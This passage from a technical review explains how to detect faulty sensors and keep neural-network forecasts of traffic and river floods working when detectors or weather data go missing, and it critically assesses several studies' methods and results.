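The allowance k keeps small residuals from accumulating, and a second sum detects readings that are too low. With one reading a day, k = 0.5 °C and an alarm when S exceeds 5, the drifting thermometer triggers the alarm on day 15 instead of day 30, if we ignore noise. But persistent errors in the virtual sensor's estimates also accumulate. If it estimates 0.6 °C too low throughout the winter, S grows by 0.1 a day and the alarm sounds after about seven weeks, even though the thermometer works.

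In Brussels, Mohandas Sivakumar and colleagues used cumulative sums and other statistical tests to detect when a device's sensors no longer agree. Their monitor does not identify which sensor is faulty. They injected the drift themselves and had 9 to 68 days of data per device, so the results do not show how well the monitor would detect a sensor ageing over a year.

*Tureis* includes drift among its injected faults, but each test lasts only six hours, and the input format is poorly suited to slow drift. For each numeric sensor, the software records how often the sensor reports each minute and how sharply its readings change, but not their values. If a thermometer suddenly began to read 5 °C too high and stayed there, its input to the network would look normal again after the jump.

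### Why most alarms can be false

Imagine a city with 1,000 sensors, of which 10 are faulty. A detector catches 95% of faulty sensors and wrongly flags 2% of healthy ones. It therefore flags 9.5 faulty sensors on average, and 19.8 of the 990 healthy ones. Of about 29 alarms, only about 10 are right, so a technician who visits every flagged sensor will find nothing wrong at two out of three. In general, if a share p of sensors is faulty, and the detector flags a share d of faulty sensors and a share f of healthy ones, then

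share of alarms that are right = pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f)

Most of this detector's alarms are false because healthy sensors far outnumber faulty ones. For at least half of its alarms to be correct, it would have to flag fewer than 1% of healthy sensors.

Tests often hide this problem because faults are far more common in them than in real systems. If 500 of the 1,000 sensors were faulty, the same detector would raise 475 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so 98% of its alarms would be correct. *Tureis* tested detection on equal numbers of faulty and fault-free six-hour periods, so precision would be lower in a home where sensors rarely fail.

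More frequent checks produce more false alarms. If the detector checked each sensor every hour, and its false alarms were independent, it would flag 38% of the healthy sensors at least once a day. Engineers can reduce this by requiring several suspicious readings before an alarm, but then real faults take longer to detect. Tematelewo considers it reasonable for operators of weather networks to combine several days of rain data, since an unnecessary technician visit is costly. However, a flood-warning service needs measurements every 5 to 10 minutes, so it cannot wait days to detect a fault.

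Rain gauges make this choice especially hard. A blocked gauge reads zero, which is also the most common correct value in most places. Comparing it with its neighbours helps only on rainy days, and even then it may rain at one station and stay dry a few kilometres away. At the time of the study, the African network used an automated method that produced too many false alarms, could not handle missing readings and needed at least a year of data from each station and its neighbours.

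### Real events that look like faults

In the greenhouse example, thermometer A read 30 °C while B and C read 20 °C. A small fire next to A would have produced the same readings and residuals. The software would have classified the fire as a sensor fault and replaced the only reading that revealed it. A different type of sensor, such as a smoke or carbon monoxide detector, could help distinguish a fire from a faulty thermometer.

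Automated checks can mistake real extremes for sensor faults. This happened in HadISD, a global collection of weather-station records with automated quality control, although the error came from a statistical rule rather than a neural network. In late June 2021, a heatwave in western North America broke some temperature records by up to 5 °C. HadISD's *The June 2021 North American Heatwave and v3.1.2.202106p* (2021) describes how the software removed the highest readings at Agassiz, British Columbia, from 27 to 29 June after comparing them with past June temperatures at the same station. Agreement with neighbouring stations can cancel the flag on moderately unusual values, but these were so far outside the record that the software rejected them without that option. HadISD stores rejected readings in a separate field, so users could restore them. If a system overwrites a suspicious reading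 with an estimate, users can't restore the original unless the system also keeps it.

Wildfire smoke causes similar problems for networks of cheap air-quality sensors, because the readings of neighbouring devices can differ widely as smoke moves in. Illson and Barkjohn (2026), in *A tuneable framework for outlier detection in PM2.5 air sensor networks*, developed a rule that raises no alarm while the neighbourhood is in disorder. It sorts readings into air-quality categories and calculates three quantities:

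- The entropy, H = −Σ p(x) log p(x), where p(x) is the share of devices in category x. It is low when most devices agree.
- The information content of the suspect device's category, I = −log p(x). It is high when few devices report that category.
- The distance between the device's category and the average category of its neighbours.

The rule flags a device only if the entropy is low and the other two quantities are high. For example, it flags a device that reports hazardous air when its 19 neighbours report good air, but does not yet flag the device if the neighbours' readings are spread over five categories.

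Illson and Barkjohn tested the rule on 11 real smoke events, injecting faults into 176 devices one at a time. One of the five fault types imitated an owner taking an outdoor sensor inside during the smoke, where it still works but no longer measures outdoor air. Among faults that changed the air-quality category, the rule caught between 83% and 98.5%, depending on the fault type. These are best-case figures, because they count a fault as caught if any of the thousands of settings tried flagged it in even one hour. With the best setting for each fault type, the rule wrongly flagged at most 2% of normal readings.

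The rule misses most faults that leave a device in roughly the same category as its neighbours. When Illson and Barkjohn counted every hour of every injected fault, the rule had an F1 score of 0.42, while their best boosted-tree model, which also used the past few hours of readings, scored 0.88. When they counted only faults large enough for the rule to detect, the rule scored 0.87 and the best tree model 0.45. The rule also raised false alarms where it compared devices in separate valleys, since smoke can fill one valley but not the next.

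### Simulated faults and real ones

Developers rarely have enough recordings of broken sensors to train a detector, so they usually simulate faults. *Sensing the Unknowns* (Attarha and Förster, 2024) examines how much the type of simulation matters by training detectors on different simulated faults and testing them on readings from sensors that really were faulty. Heat had damaged a carbon dioxide sensor and a combined temperature and humidity sensor, a second combined sensor had aged through long use, and a third had soil and debris on its surface. A reading counted as abnormal if it differed from the correct value by more than the manufacturer's stated accuracy.

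They simulated most faults with the formula

faulty reading = α × true reading + β + η

where α is a scaling factor, β a constant bias and η random noise. Some training sets contained a single type of fault, such as drift, and others combined several. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a support vector classifier, a machine-learning method that draws a boundary between normal and abnormal readings and is not a neural network.

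| Faults in the training data | Humidity, degraded sensor | Humidity, soiled sensor | Temperature, aged sensor | Carbon dioxide, heated sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 61.3 | 44.1 | 61.9 | 50.1 |
| Drift only | 61.3 | 44.1 | 61.9 | 62.8 |
| Bias only | 70.5 | 79.3 | 38.6 | 81.3 |
| Scaling only | 79.3 | 77.9 | 61.4 | 87.6 |
| Noise, bias and scaling | 84.4 | 83.4 | 65.7 | 88.6 |
| Real faults | 85.3 | 84.8 | 63.1 | 88.9 |

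Training on all three effects together worked almost as well as training on real faults, and slightly better for temperature. Training on noise alone was useless, since the resulting scores for all four sensors match those of a classifier that gives every reading the same label, which is "normal" by Attarha and Förster's definitions. Even the best temperature detector was only about four percentage points more accurate than such a classifier.

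The accuracies are probably somewhat optimistic, because Attarha and Förster tried several fault sizes for each simulation and reported the best result. They also tested a convolutional neural network, but its published scores are inconsistent. In the degraded-humidity test, for example, one version's reported accuracy is 86.4%, but its precision and F1 score imply about 61%. The study therefore supports combined fault simulations for the support vector classifier but provides little evidence about neural networks.

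The test data were also roughly balanced between normal and abnormal readings. Judging by its scores in the degraded-humidity test, the detector trained on all three effects found about 74% of abnormal readings and wrongly flagged about 9% of normal ones. At those rates, if only 1% of readings were abnormal, about 8% of its alarms would be correct.

The results from 2026 do not establish how well detectors work in the field, because all the scores come from injected faults. The scores are also not comparable, because *Tureis* counts correctly located sensors, Illson and Barkjohn count flagged hours and smoke events, and Mohandas Sivakumar and colleagues look for disagreement within a device. Illson and Barkjohn also ran their methods on nine months of ordinary readings from 19,562 devices, then checked a sample of the alarms by hand and sorted them into faulty devices, very local pollution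 and false alarms. This kind of check can show what share of alarms is correct under real conditions. Estimating how many faults the methods miss would also require inspecting devices that raised no alarm.

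## Traffic forecasts when road detectors stop reporting

A road detector is a sensor, usually a loop of wire in the pavement, that registers the vehicles above it. When a detector stops transmitting, the traffic centre can tell from the missing readings, so it does not need residuals or a classifier to find the fault. If a neural network combines readings from many detectors, the missing readings can still spoil its forecasts, even for roads whose own detectors work.

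### Why forecasters combine detectors

Traffic at one place often reaches another later. If a detector counts a surge of cars at 07:30, a detector ten minutes down the road will probably count it around 07:40. Queues spread in the opposite direction, so detectors further down the road also help forecast traffic behind them. A model that treats each detector separately can detect the surge only when it arrives.

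In *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors*, Shabanpour, Khademi and colleagues (2026) measured this advantage by comparing two neural networks on three sets of vehicle counts from California freeways: PEMS03 (358 detectors), PEMS04 (307) and PEMS08 (170). SOFTS, a coupled model, pools information from all detectors, while PatchTST, an independent model, forecasts each detector's counts from its own past counts. With every detector working, SOFTS had a lower mean squared error than PatchTST, by 42.9% on PEMS03, 62.8% on PEMS04 and 39.2% on PEMS08.

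The advantage depends on how far ahead the model forecasts. On PEMS03, its mean squared error was 42.9% lower for forecasts covering the next four hours but only 11.7% lower for the next hour. Squaring the errors makes such gaps look larger. The root mean square error was about 24% lower for four hours and about 6% lower for one hour.

Other independent models come closer to the coupled ones. *A Critical Audit of Spatiotemporal Forecasting Benchmark Datasets and Models* (Martin, Heilig and colleagues, 2026) lists average errors for one-hour forecasts on the same three datasets. Graph WaveNet, a coupled network, had errors 9% to 13% lower than a network that treats each detector alone. But STID, which passes no messages between detectors and learns patterns for each location, time of day and day of the week, had lower errors than Graph WaveNet on PEMS04 and PEMS08. Some of SOFTS's advantage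 over PatchTST may therefore be achievable without coupling.

### How a dark detector affects the others

Suppose software rescales the readings from four detectors, A to D, so that each detector's long-run average is 0, and each rescaled reading is 2 during the morning rush. A simple coupled model averages the four readings into a shared summary and forecasts each detector's next value as the midpoint between its own reading and the summary. The summary is 2, so the forecast for A is (2 + 2)/2 = 2.

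Now suppose C and D stop reporting, and the software fills in their average of 0. The summary falls to (2 + 2 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1, and the forecast for A drops to (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5, although A still works and reads 2. The forecast for B also drops to 1.5. An independent model would still forecast 2 for both.

SOFTS works in a similar way but pools embeddings instead of readings. It converts each detector's last eight hours of readings into a vector of numbers, called an embedding, then pools all the embeddings into one shared vector and attaches it to each detector's own embedding before forecasting. If the software replaces a detector's missing readings with that detector's average, SOFTS receives eight hours of constant traffic, too light for the morning rush and too heavy for the middle of the night.

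### Switching off half the network

To measure how outages affect forecasts, Shabanpour and colleagues randomly divided each network's detectors into two halves. One half never failed, and they scored forecasts only for these detectors. They simulated outages in 40%, 80% and then all of the other half, replacing each failed detector's readings with their average from the training data. SOFTS itself worked as designed. PatchTST forecasts each detector using only that detector's own readings, so its error on the healthy half stayed constant, which makes it a convenient reference.

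On PEMS03, the advantage of SOFTS over PatchTST fell from 42.9% to 8.6% when 40% of the whole network stopped reporting, and to −7.4% when half did. The coupled model was then worse than the independent one, even though the score included only working detectors. With half the network not reporting, the advantage fell from 62.8% to 35.8% on PEMS04 and from 39.2% to 29.1% on PEMS08, so coupling still helped on both datasets. The size of the original advantage did not predict the loss, since PEMS04 started with the largest advantage but lost only about half as many percentage points as PEMS03.

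### Latent Channel Completion

Shabanpour and colleagues propose a repair called Latent Channel Completion (LCC), which fills in the missing embeddings instead of the missing readings. Built into SOFTS, it works as follows:

1. **Embed.** The network converts each detector's last 96 readings into an embedding of 512 numbers.
2. **Mask.** The monitoring system supplies a list of dark detectors. The software replaces each of their embeddings with the same learned vector, which marks an unknown value.
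3. **Complete.** An added block of layers pools the embeddings and predicts the missing ones from those of the working detectors.
4. **Forecast.** The usual layers of SOFTS pool the original embeddings of the working detectors with the predicted ones, and produce the forecast.

If no detector is dark, the software skips the second and third steps, and the network runs like ordinary SOFTS.

In the four-detector example, the completion block might learn that the detectors tend to rise and fall together. It would then fill in 2 for C and D, which restores both the summary and the forecast for A to 2.

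Every detector that stops reporting gets the same marker, and the completion block appears to have no weights specific to individual detectors, since LCC has 5.07 million parameters whether the network has 170 detectors or 358. If so, the block predicts the same embedding for every detector that has stopped reporting. This can be good enough for forecasting traffic at the detectors that still work. For example, if C and D would have read 1 and 3, filling in 2 for both is wrong for each but keeps their average correct. The shared embedding would be a poor basis for forecasting traffic at C or D, but the study does not score forecasts for detectors that have stopped reporting.

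The network may not need to predict embeddings. Averaging only the available ones would also restore the summary to 2 in the example, but Shabanpour and colleagues did not test this simpler method.

### Training with and without gaps

During training, the software masks each detector with a probability of 30% and adjusts the network to reduce a loss with three parts:

L = ℓ(ψ(H), Y) + ℓ(ψ(H\*), Y) + λ · L_comp

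H stands for the original embeddings, H\* for the embeddings with predictions in place of the masked ones, ψ for the layers that pool and forecast, Y for the traffic that followed, and ℓ for the squared forecast error.

The first part of the loss trains the network to forecast from complete data. The second trains the same layers to forecast when some embeddings are predictions. The third, L_comp, is the average squared distance between the predicted embeddings and the real ones, and has a weight of λ = 0.1. The software treats the real embeddings as fixed targets in L_comp because the network could otherwise reduce the distance by making all embeddings alike, which would make them useless for forecasting.

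The first part addresses a weakness of the sensor dropout in MuViS-C, which rarely trained the network on complete inputs. LCC trains on complete inputs at every step, which roughly doubles the computation per step. Its error on complete inputs was no higher than that of SOFTS. The masking probability had little effect on PEMS03, where values of 10%, 30% and 50% gave advantages within 1.1 percentage points of one another when half the detectors were not reporting.

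### Mean substitution, ridge imputation and completion

Shabanpour and colleagues also compared LCC with ridge imputation, which estimates the missing readings themselves and passes them to an unmodified SOFTS. For each detector c, it finds weights wⱼ for the other detectors that minimise

Σₜ (x_c(t) − Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ(t))² + α Σⱼ wⱼ²

The first term is the squared error on past readings. The second penalises large weights, with α = 1 in this study. The penalty matters because neighbouring detectors often give almost the same reading. If two neighbours both read 10, weights of 50 and −49 give an estimate of 10, and so do weights of 0.5 and 0.5. But if the first neighbour's reading rises to 11, the large weights give 60 and the small ones 10.5.

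The table shows mean squared errors on the working detectors, calculated from the study's percentages and scaled so that PatchTST's error is 100. In every row except the first, half the detectors have stopped reporting.

| Method | PEMS03 | PEMS04 | PEMS08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOFTS, all detectors working | 57 | 37 | 61 |
| SOFTS with mean substitution | 107 | 64 | 71 |
| SOFTS with ridge imputation | 66 | 51 | not reported |
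| LCC without the list of dark detectors | 77 | 50 | 67 |
| LCC | 58 | 36 | 51 |

Ridge imputation lowered the error by 38.5% on PEMS03 and 20.3% on PEMS04 compared with mean substitution. On PEMS03, this removed most of the error that the missing detectors had added. LCC's error was 13.9% lower than ridge imputation's on PEMS03 and 28.6% lower on PEMS04. About 3 percentage points of this lead don't come from how LCC handles missing data, because it was already about 3% better in this comparison when every detector worked.

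Shabanpour and colleagues say LCC does better because predicting an embedding is a lower-dimensional problem than reconstructing readings, but in their settings an embedding has 512 numbers and the readings behind it only 96. LCC has other advantages over ridge imputation. It can learn non-linear relationships, and its forecasting layers are trained on completed embeddings, whereas the SOFTS network that receives the ridge estimates is trained only on real readings. The researchers also fitted the ridge equations only once per network. If those equations rely on detectors that later stop reporting, fitting new ones to the remaining detectors could improve the estimates.

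Mean substitution is also a weak baseline, because traffic follows a strong daily pattern. The study does not test filling the gap with the detector's average for the same time of day, which would at least distinguish rush hour from night.

### Completion or masked training

Training with masks might by itself make a network less sensitive to gaps. To separate this effect from that of completion, Shabanpour and colleagues ran the trained LCC network without the list of detectors that had stopped reporting, so it treated the substituted averages as readings. With half the detectors not reporting, its error rose by 33.4% on PEMS03, 37.6% on PEMS04 and 31.1% on PEMS08. They conclude that the benefit comes from completion, not masked training.

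The table supports the weaker conclusion that completion helps on all three networks but contributes less than LCC's training on PEMS03. On that network, training alone lowers the error from 107 to 77, and adding completion lowers it to 58. Training therefore accounts for about 60% of the improvement on PEMS03, half on PEMS04 and a fifth on PEMS08.

Another odd result on PEMS08 is that LCC's error was about 15% lower with half the detectors not reporting than with all of them working. The predicted embeddings may be less noisy than the real ones, or the result may be partly chance, since the researchers trained each model only twice. Two runs are enough to distinguish 107 from 58, but not to rank methods that differ by a point or two.

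### Where completion adds little

Completion preserves a coupled model's advantage over an independent one, so it helps little where one detector's readings do little to predict another's. Shabanpour and colleagues also tested LCC on the electricity consumption of 321 customers, where the coupled model's advantage was only 4.4% with complete data. With half the channels not reporting, LCC kept an advantage of 4.3%, and withholding the list of those channels made no difference. On a dataset of road occupancy, the advantage was 0.7% with complete data. The researchers therefore suggest that operators first compare a coupled and an independent model on complete data, and use the independent one if the gap is small.

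Short outages are another weakness of LCC. When a detector stops reporting, LCC discards all its earlier readings from the eight-hour window. On PEMS03, LCC's error was 47.0% lower than the error from carrying the last reading forward when the outage filled the whole window, but only 9.4% lower when the outage covered the last two hours.

### How often road detectors fail

Rajagopal and Varaiya (2007), in *Health of California's Loop Detector System*, studied records from the state's roughly 25,000 freeway sensors. On a typical day in late 2005, about 35% of the sensors failed automatic checks. The share was about 40% in the San Francisco Bay Area and 35% around Los Angeles, but only 5% around San Diego. Rajagopal and Varaiya attributed San Diego's low rate to a history of good maintenance.

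More recent figures are somewhat better. In 2014 the state's transport department, Caltrans, was still missing its target of 70% working detectors, which it blamed on ageing equipment, construction work, copper theft and too few maintenance staff (Caltrans, 2014). Caltrans' *'Signals, Signs and Sensors' High on Fix-It List* reports that 75% of detection stations had acceptable uptime in August 2019. Caltrans' *Next Generation C1 Loop Detector Reader* (2025) reports that about 30% of the data from roadside stations is unusable, with little improvement over a decade. The California Transportation Commission (2025) reports that 78.8% of all traffic management equipment, including signs and signals, was in good condition at the end of 2024. In its *2025/26 Performance Benchmark Report* (2026), Caltrans expects to reach the target of 90% by 2027.

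Shabanpour and colleagues tested outages of 20% and 40%, on either side of 30%. With 20% of the network's detectors out, LCC's error was 4.3% lower than ridge imputation's on PEMS03 and 6.7% lower on PEMS04. With 40% out, it was 8.0% and 18.8% lower. Most of the PEMS03 gap at 20% was present even when every detector worked, so ridge imputation may be good enough at that level for an operator who already runs a coupled model.

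Software detects many of these faults too late for a forecast. In the system that Rajagopal and Varaiya studied, it checked each sensor's data at midnight for stuck values, too many zeros and implausibly high readings. A loop that sticks at 07:00 would still be classed as healthy during the morning rush. The checks did not test accuracy, and Rajagopal and Varaiya expected a significantly higher failure rate if they did. LCC cannot help with a faulty loop that is not on its list.

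About 24% of Bay Area sensors and 16% of those around Los Angeles never worked during the 27 months of the study, so a developer could leave them out of the model instead of filling in their missing data. Most of the others failed and recovered repeatedly. In 2006, 61% of Bay Area failures lasted a single day. A repair programme nevertheless used one day's report to choose which loop detectors to visit, and two-thirds of those its crews visited showed no improvement.

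### Failures in clusters

The tests of LCC switched off detectors at random, which leaves working detectors scattered among those that are off. When half the network is off, the chance that ten particular neighbours are all off is only about 1 in 1,000.

Real detectors share equipment. In the system that Rajagopal and Varaiya describe, the loops in all lanes at one location connect to one roadside controller, and up to 20 controllers can share a telephone line. If each controller serves four loops, one broken line can stop data from 80 loops, which is a common-cause failure. The records show days on which many sensors sent nothing, probably because several lines failed or the central computer could not reach many modems. Permanent failures were less clustered. In 2004, about 100 Bay Area controllers had permanently lost all their loops, while about 600 had lost only some.

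Outages can also depend on the traffic. *Modeling Information Blackouts in Missing Not-At-Random Time Series Data* (Sunesh, Ma and Nilol, 2026) used a year of data from 147 detectors in Seattle, with about 5% of readings missing, to predict which detectors would not be reporting five minutes later. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions from simple features of the observed data scored 0.685, and those from a statistical model's estimate of the overall traffic state scored 0.784. This is evidence against purely random failure, but it does not prove that traffic causes outages, since the model did not include weather or maintenance work.

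In Seattle, accounting for this dependence reduced the error only slightly, from 4.26 to 4.18 miles per hour, when Sunesh and colleagues hid additional stretches of data and reconstructed the speeds. In a second dataset, where they created outages that depended on the traffic, it reduced the error of 30-minute forecasts by 6.3%. Shabanpour and colleagues acknowledge that their random outages are neither clustered nor dependent on traffic, and suggest testing LCC on recorded outages.

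### Ramp meters and incidents

Ramp meters are traffic signals that limit how many cars enter a freeway. Suppose a freeway can carry 6,000 vehicles an hour, and a controller uses a traffic forecast to fill the remaining capacity with cars from the ramp. If the forecast is correct at 5,400, the controller releases 600 cars an hour, or one every 6 seconds. If missing detector data lowers the forecast to 5,000 during the morning rush while actual traffic stays at 5,400, the controller releases 1,000 cars an hour. Total demand then reaches 6,400, and after an hour about 400 vehicles are queuing. If the forecast is too high, at 5,700, the controller releases only one car every 12 seconds, and the queue on the ramp may back up into city streets.

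This example assumes that the controller acts directly on the forecast. Caltrans says its ramp meters use current speed and occupancy readings from loops on the main road, so a dead loop can disrupt metering even when no neural network is involved. Whether better forecasts would change a ramp meter's decisions depends on its control rules, and Shabanpour and colleagues did not test this.

A bad forecast would rarely delay the discovery of a crash in California, because Caltrans generally does not use detector data to spot incidents. Usually a traveller alerts the highway patrol, which then alerts the traffic centre. The forecast could matter more afterwards, when staff estimate delays or advise drivers to take another route. If the detectors near the crash have stopped reporting and the working ones still show normal traffic, ridge imputation and LCC will probably both fill the gap with normal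 readings, because both methods rely on how the detectors' readings usually relate to one another.

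## Flood forecasts when weather data arrive late or not at all

Google's flood forecasting model combines weather data from four providers, any of which can fail to deliver on a given day. When that happens, the model averages the embeddings of the data that arrived. A team that includes Google researchers compared this method with two alternatives on 531 US rivers. In that comparison, and in an Indian study of delayed data, the researchers withheld the data on purpose and the neural networks worked as designed.

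### Four providers, two forecasts

The model estimates a river's average flow for each day up to a week ahead. A second model then predicts which areas will flood, and a public website, Flood Hub, shows the alerts on a map (Hunt, 2026, *Ask a Scientist*). Google makes flood predictions for 150 countries, where more than 2 billion people live. Some organisations act on the forecasts. In Kogi, Nigeria, the charity GiveDirectly used them to hand out cash before the water rose.

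Cohen, Amira and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*, list the four weather products that the model reads:

| Product | Provider | How it is made | Covers the coming week? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) | physics-based weather model | yes |
| GraphCast | Google DeepMind | neural network | yes |
| IMERG Early | NASA | satellite estimates of rainfall | no |
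| CPC | US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | rain gauges | no |

The model therefore has four estimates of yesterday's rain but only two of tomorrow's. If HRES and GraphCast both fail to arrive, it has no information about the coming week's weather. It does not use live readings from river gauges, so a broken gauge does not affect its forecasts.

### How one missing day can block a year of forecasts

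The model is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a series one step at a time and carries a memory, a list of numbers, from each step to the next. It uses the past 365 days of weather, so it can account for snow that falls in January and melts in April.

With this design, one missing value can spoil many forecasts. Software commonly marks a missing value as "not a number", and arithmetic with that marker produces the marker again. If the rainfall for 1 March is missing, the network's memory becomes unusable from that day on, and so does the forecast. Gauch, Kratzert and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to deal w___ missing input data* that the gap then stays in the 365-day window for a year.

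If each of four providers delivers on 99% of days, independently of the others, all four deliver on 0.99⁴ = 96% of days. A complete 365-day window needs 4 × 365 = 1,460 deliveries, and the probability of receiving them all is 0.99¹⁴⁶⁰, or about 4 in 10 million. Even if each provider delivered on 99.99% of days, about one window in seven would have a gap.

Late data do less harm than lost data. If the providers always filled their gaps within two days, only the last two days of the window could be incomplete, and the model could run 0.99⁸ ≈ 92% of the time, which still leaves about 28 days a year without a forecast.

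### Zeros, averages and attention

Gauch and colleagues compared three ways to keep an LSTM running when weather data are missing. All three deal with declared faults, meaning that the software can identify which data products are missing.

Input replacing substitutes zero for each missing value and adds a mask with one flag for each product. A small network condenses all the values and flags into one embedding, which goes to the LSTM. Letting the network learn a replacement value instead of using zero brought no meaningful improvement.

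The masked mean gives each product its own small embedding network. All the embeddings have the same length, and the software averages those of the products that arrived:

e = (m₁e₁ + m₂e₂ + m₃e₃) ÷ (m₁ + m₂ + m₃)

Here eᵢ is the embedding of product i, and mᵢ is 1 if the product arrived and 0 if it did not. Suppose each embedding is a single number, the first two are 0.6 and 0.8, and the third product is missing. The masked mean is (0.6 + 0.8)/2 = 0.70. Counting the missing product as zero would give 1.4/3 = 0.47, which might affect the LSTM in the same way as much less rain.

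The masked mean does not recover what the third product would have added. If its embedding had been 1.0, the full average would have been 0.80 instead of 0.70. The network must learn to tolerate such shifts, and Gauch, Kratzert and colleagues stress in a poster on the same work, *How to deal with missing input data*, that training must already include gaps. Google's operational model uses the masked mean, and its developers drop inputs with a probability of 10% during training.

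Attention replaces the masked mean with a weighted average. The network calculates the weights from fixed properties of the river basin (the area that drains into the river), the day's position in the window and the availability flags. In principle, it could learn to rely on one product in the mountains and another on the plains. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the embeddings 0.6 and 0.8 would give 0.65. With equal weights, attention gives the same result as the masked mean.

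### Two scores for river forecasts

The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) compares a model's squared errors with those from always predicting the river's average flow:

NSE = 1 − Σ(forecast − observed)² ÷ Σ(observed − average)²

A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than always forecasting the average observed flow scores 0. If the observed flows on three days are 1, 2 and 9, their average is 4, and forecasts of 2, 2 and 7 score 1 − 5/38 = 0.87.

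The Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE) combines three properties of the forecast:

KGE = 1 − √((r − 1)² + (α − 1)² + (β − 1)²)

The correlation r shows whether the forecast rises and falls at the right times, α is the ratio of forecast to observed variability, and β is the same ratio for average flow. A forecast with perfect timing and the right average but half the observed variability scores 0.5. Always predicting the average scores about −0.41 (taking r as 0), so a KGE of 0 does not mean the same as an NSE of 0.

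### Three experiments on 531 rivers

Gauch and colleagues used three historical US weather products, Daymet, Maurer and NLDAS. Each supplies daily precipitation, solar radiation, vapour pressure, and minimum and maximum temperature. The researchers trained the networks on nine years of data, tested them on ten other years, and repeated each training run three times.

In the first experiment, each weather product was hidden on each day with a fixed probability, from 0% to 60% in steps of 10 points. At 60%, all three products were missing on about 22% of days (0.6³). Accuracy fell as gaps became more frequent, and the drop in NSE was roughly the same for all three designs. On KGE, the masked mean was significantly better than input replacing at every level except 20%, and attention was generally the worst except when gaps were most frequent.

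The researchers trained and tested the networks at the same gap rate, so the experiment does not show whether training with gaps reduces accuracy on days when all the data arrive, as sensor dropout did in MuViS-C.

The second experiment removed one or two products entirely, as when a provider closes down. The researchers compared the methods with networks trained on only the remaining products. With one product left, these networks were significantly better than the masked mean and attention, except when that product was NLDAS. But the differences were tiny, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores) below 0.1. If the scores were normally distributed, a random river under the better method would outscore a random river under the other less than 53% of the time. The differences were even smaller with two products left. Input replacing tended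 to perform worst.

These results favour a single network that tolerates gaps. Training a specialist network for every combination of weather products would take seven networks for three products and 15 for four. A tolerant network still loses accuracy when a product is missing, but it loses little more than a specialist would.

In the third experiment, NLDAS was available only for 51 basins around the Ohio, Cumberland and Tennessee rivers, to imitate a country with its own high-quality weather data. The other 480 basins had only the other two products. All three designs improved on a network that used two products everywhere. However, a network trained on just the 51 basins with all three products was significantly better than input replacing and attention, and about as good as the masked mean. Gauch and colleagues suspect that the 51 basins were too similar and too easy to predict for training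 data from the other basins to help.

NLDAS gives the worst forecasts of the three products when used alone, but an earlier study found that removing it from the full set harms the forecasts most. In their *Responses to Reviews* (2025), Gauch and colleagues suggest that its errors have little in common with those of the other two. A product that forecasts poorly alone can therefore be a valuable backup if it tends to be wrong on different days from the others.

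### Why attention did not beat a simple average

Attention performed worse than the masked mean, even though it can do everything the masked mean can. Gauch and colleagues examined the learned attention weights and found that nearly all stayed close to one third for each product. The network had learned roughly the plain average that is built into the masked mean. The second set of *Responses to Reviews* (2025) reports a similar pattern whether no data or 60% of the data were missing.

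This is probably because the three products are similar in quality, so preferring one gains little. The researchers also checked whether the weights changed when rivers rose or fell, or when one product's rainfall was far from the average, but found no pattern. Attention might do better where quality varies more, for example between a dense national network of rain gauges and a coarse global product.

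### What losing a forecast would cost

The 531-river experiments estimate flow from past weather, so they do not test the effect of a missing weather forecast. Cohen and colleagues provide some evidence on this by comparing Google's model with a version trained without GraphCast. For rivers with flow records in the training data, the median NSE for the current day was 0.83 with GraphCast and 0.78 without it. For forecasts seven days ahead, the scores were 0.64 and 0.50. For rivers without such records, the seven-day scores were 0.48 and 0.37.

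GraphCast therefore matters most for the later days, when much of the water in the river will come from rain that has not yet fallen. The comparison only approximates an outage, because the second version never relied on GraphCast. A model that learned to use GraphCast and then lost it could do somewhat worse.

### Data that are always late

*Physics-guided Emulators Reveal Resilience and Fragility under Operational Latencies and Outages* (Dubey, Ghosh and Bhatia, 2025) lists typical delays in normal service. ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, arrives about five days late. NASA publishes IMERG rainfall data three times, after about 4 hours, 12 to 14 hours and three months. Forecasters can use the last version to train a model, but it arrives too late for flood warnings.

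Dubey and colleagues built an emulator, a neural network that imitates the slower physics-based model behind the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS). One LSTM reads the past 365 days of data, and a second uses the first one's memory and any available weather data to predict the next ten days of river flow. Both receive a mask that marks missing values. Training penalises predictions that break the water balance, in which rain must equal evaporation plus river flow plus the change in soil moisture.

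The researchers compared a baseline with four cases:

| Case | Past weather | Weather for the next ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | complete | all ERA5 variables |
| 1 | complete | five ERA5 variables |
| 2 | complete | rainfall only, from the final version of IMERG |
| 3 | most recent days missing | none |
| 4 | most recent days missing | HRES forecasts |

Only cases 3 and 4 resemble live forecasting. In the others, the emulator receives the weather that actually followed, as if the weather forecast had been perfect.

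Case 3 was generally the worst, and its accuracy declined faster after the fifth day. Case 2 did at least as well as case 1 in most comparisons, so rainfall alone supplied most of the useful information about the coming days. The table shows the median scores for cases 3 and 4. The F1 score measures how well the emulator predicts peaks in river flow to within a day.

| Basins | NSE with HRES | NSE without | F1 with HRES | F1 without |
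|---|---|---|---|---|
| 395 US basins with little human influence | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 5,149 US basins, some with dams or irrigation | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 191 heavily managed Indian basins | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.46 |

Dubey and colleagues conclude that performance declines smoothly instead of collapsing. The order of the cases supports this, but the size of the decline is uncertain because a figure caption in the study gives much smaller losses, with F1 falling from 0.81 to 0.78 in the first group and NSE by about 0.03. The HRES data cover only 2016 to 2019, which left no separate test period for case 4. This may explain why case 4 has a higher NSE (0.90) than the baseline, which the study gives as 0.65 in one place and about 0.8 in another.

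The scores also measure agreement with GloFAS, not with real rivers, so they do not fall when the emulator and GloFAS both miss a flood. The F1 score counts peaks above the 80th percentile of flow. A river exceeds that level on about 73 days a year, so most of these peaks are not floods.

### Outages during storms and products that are wrong

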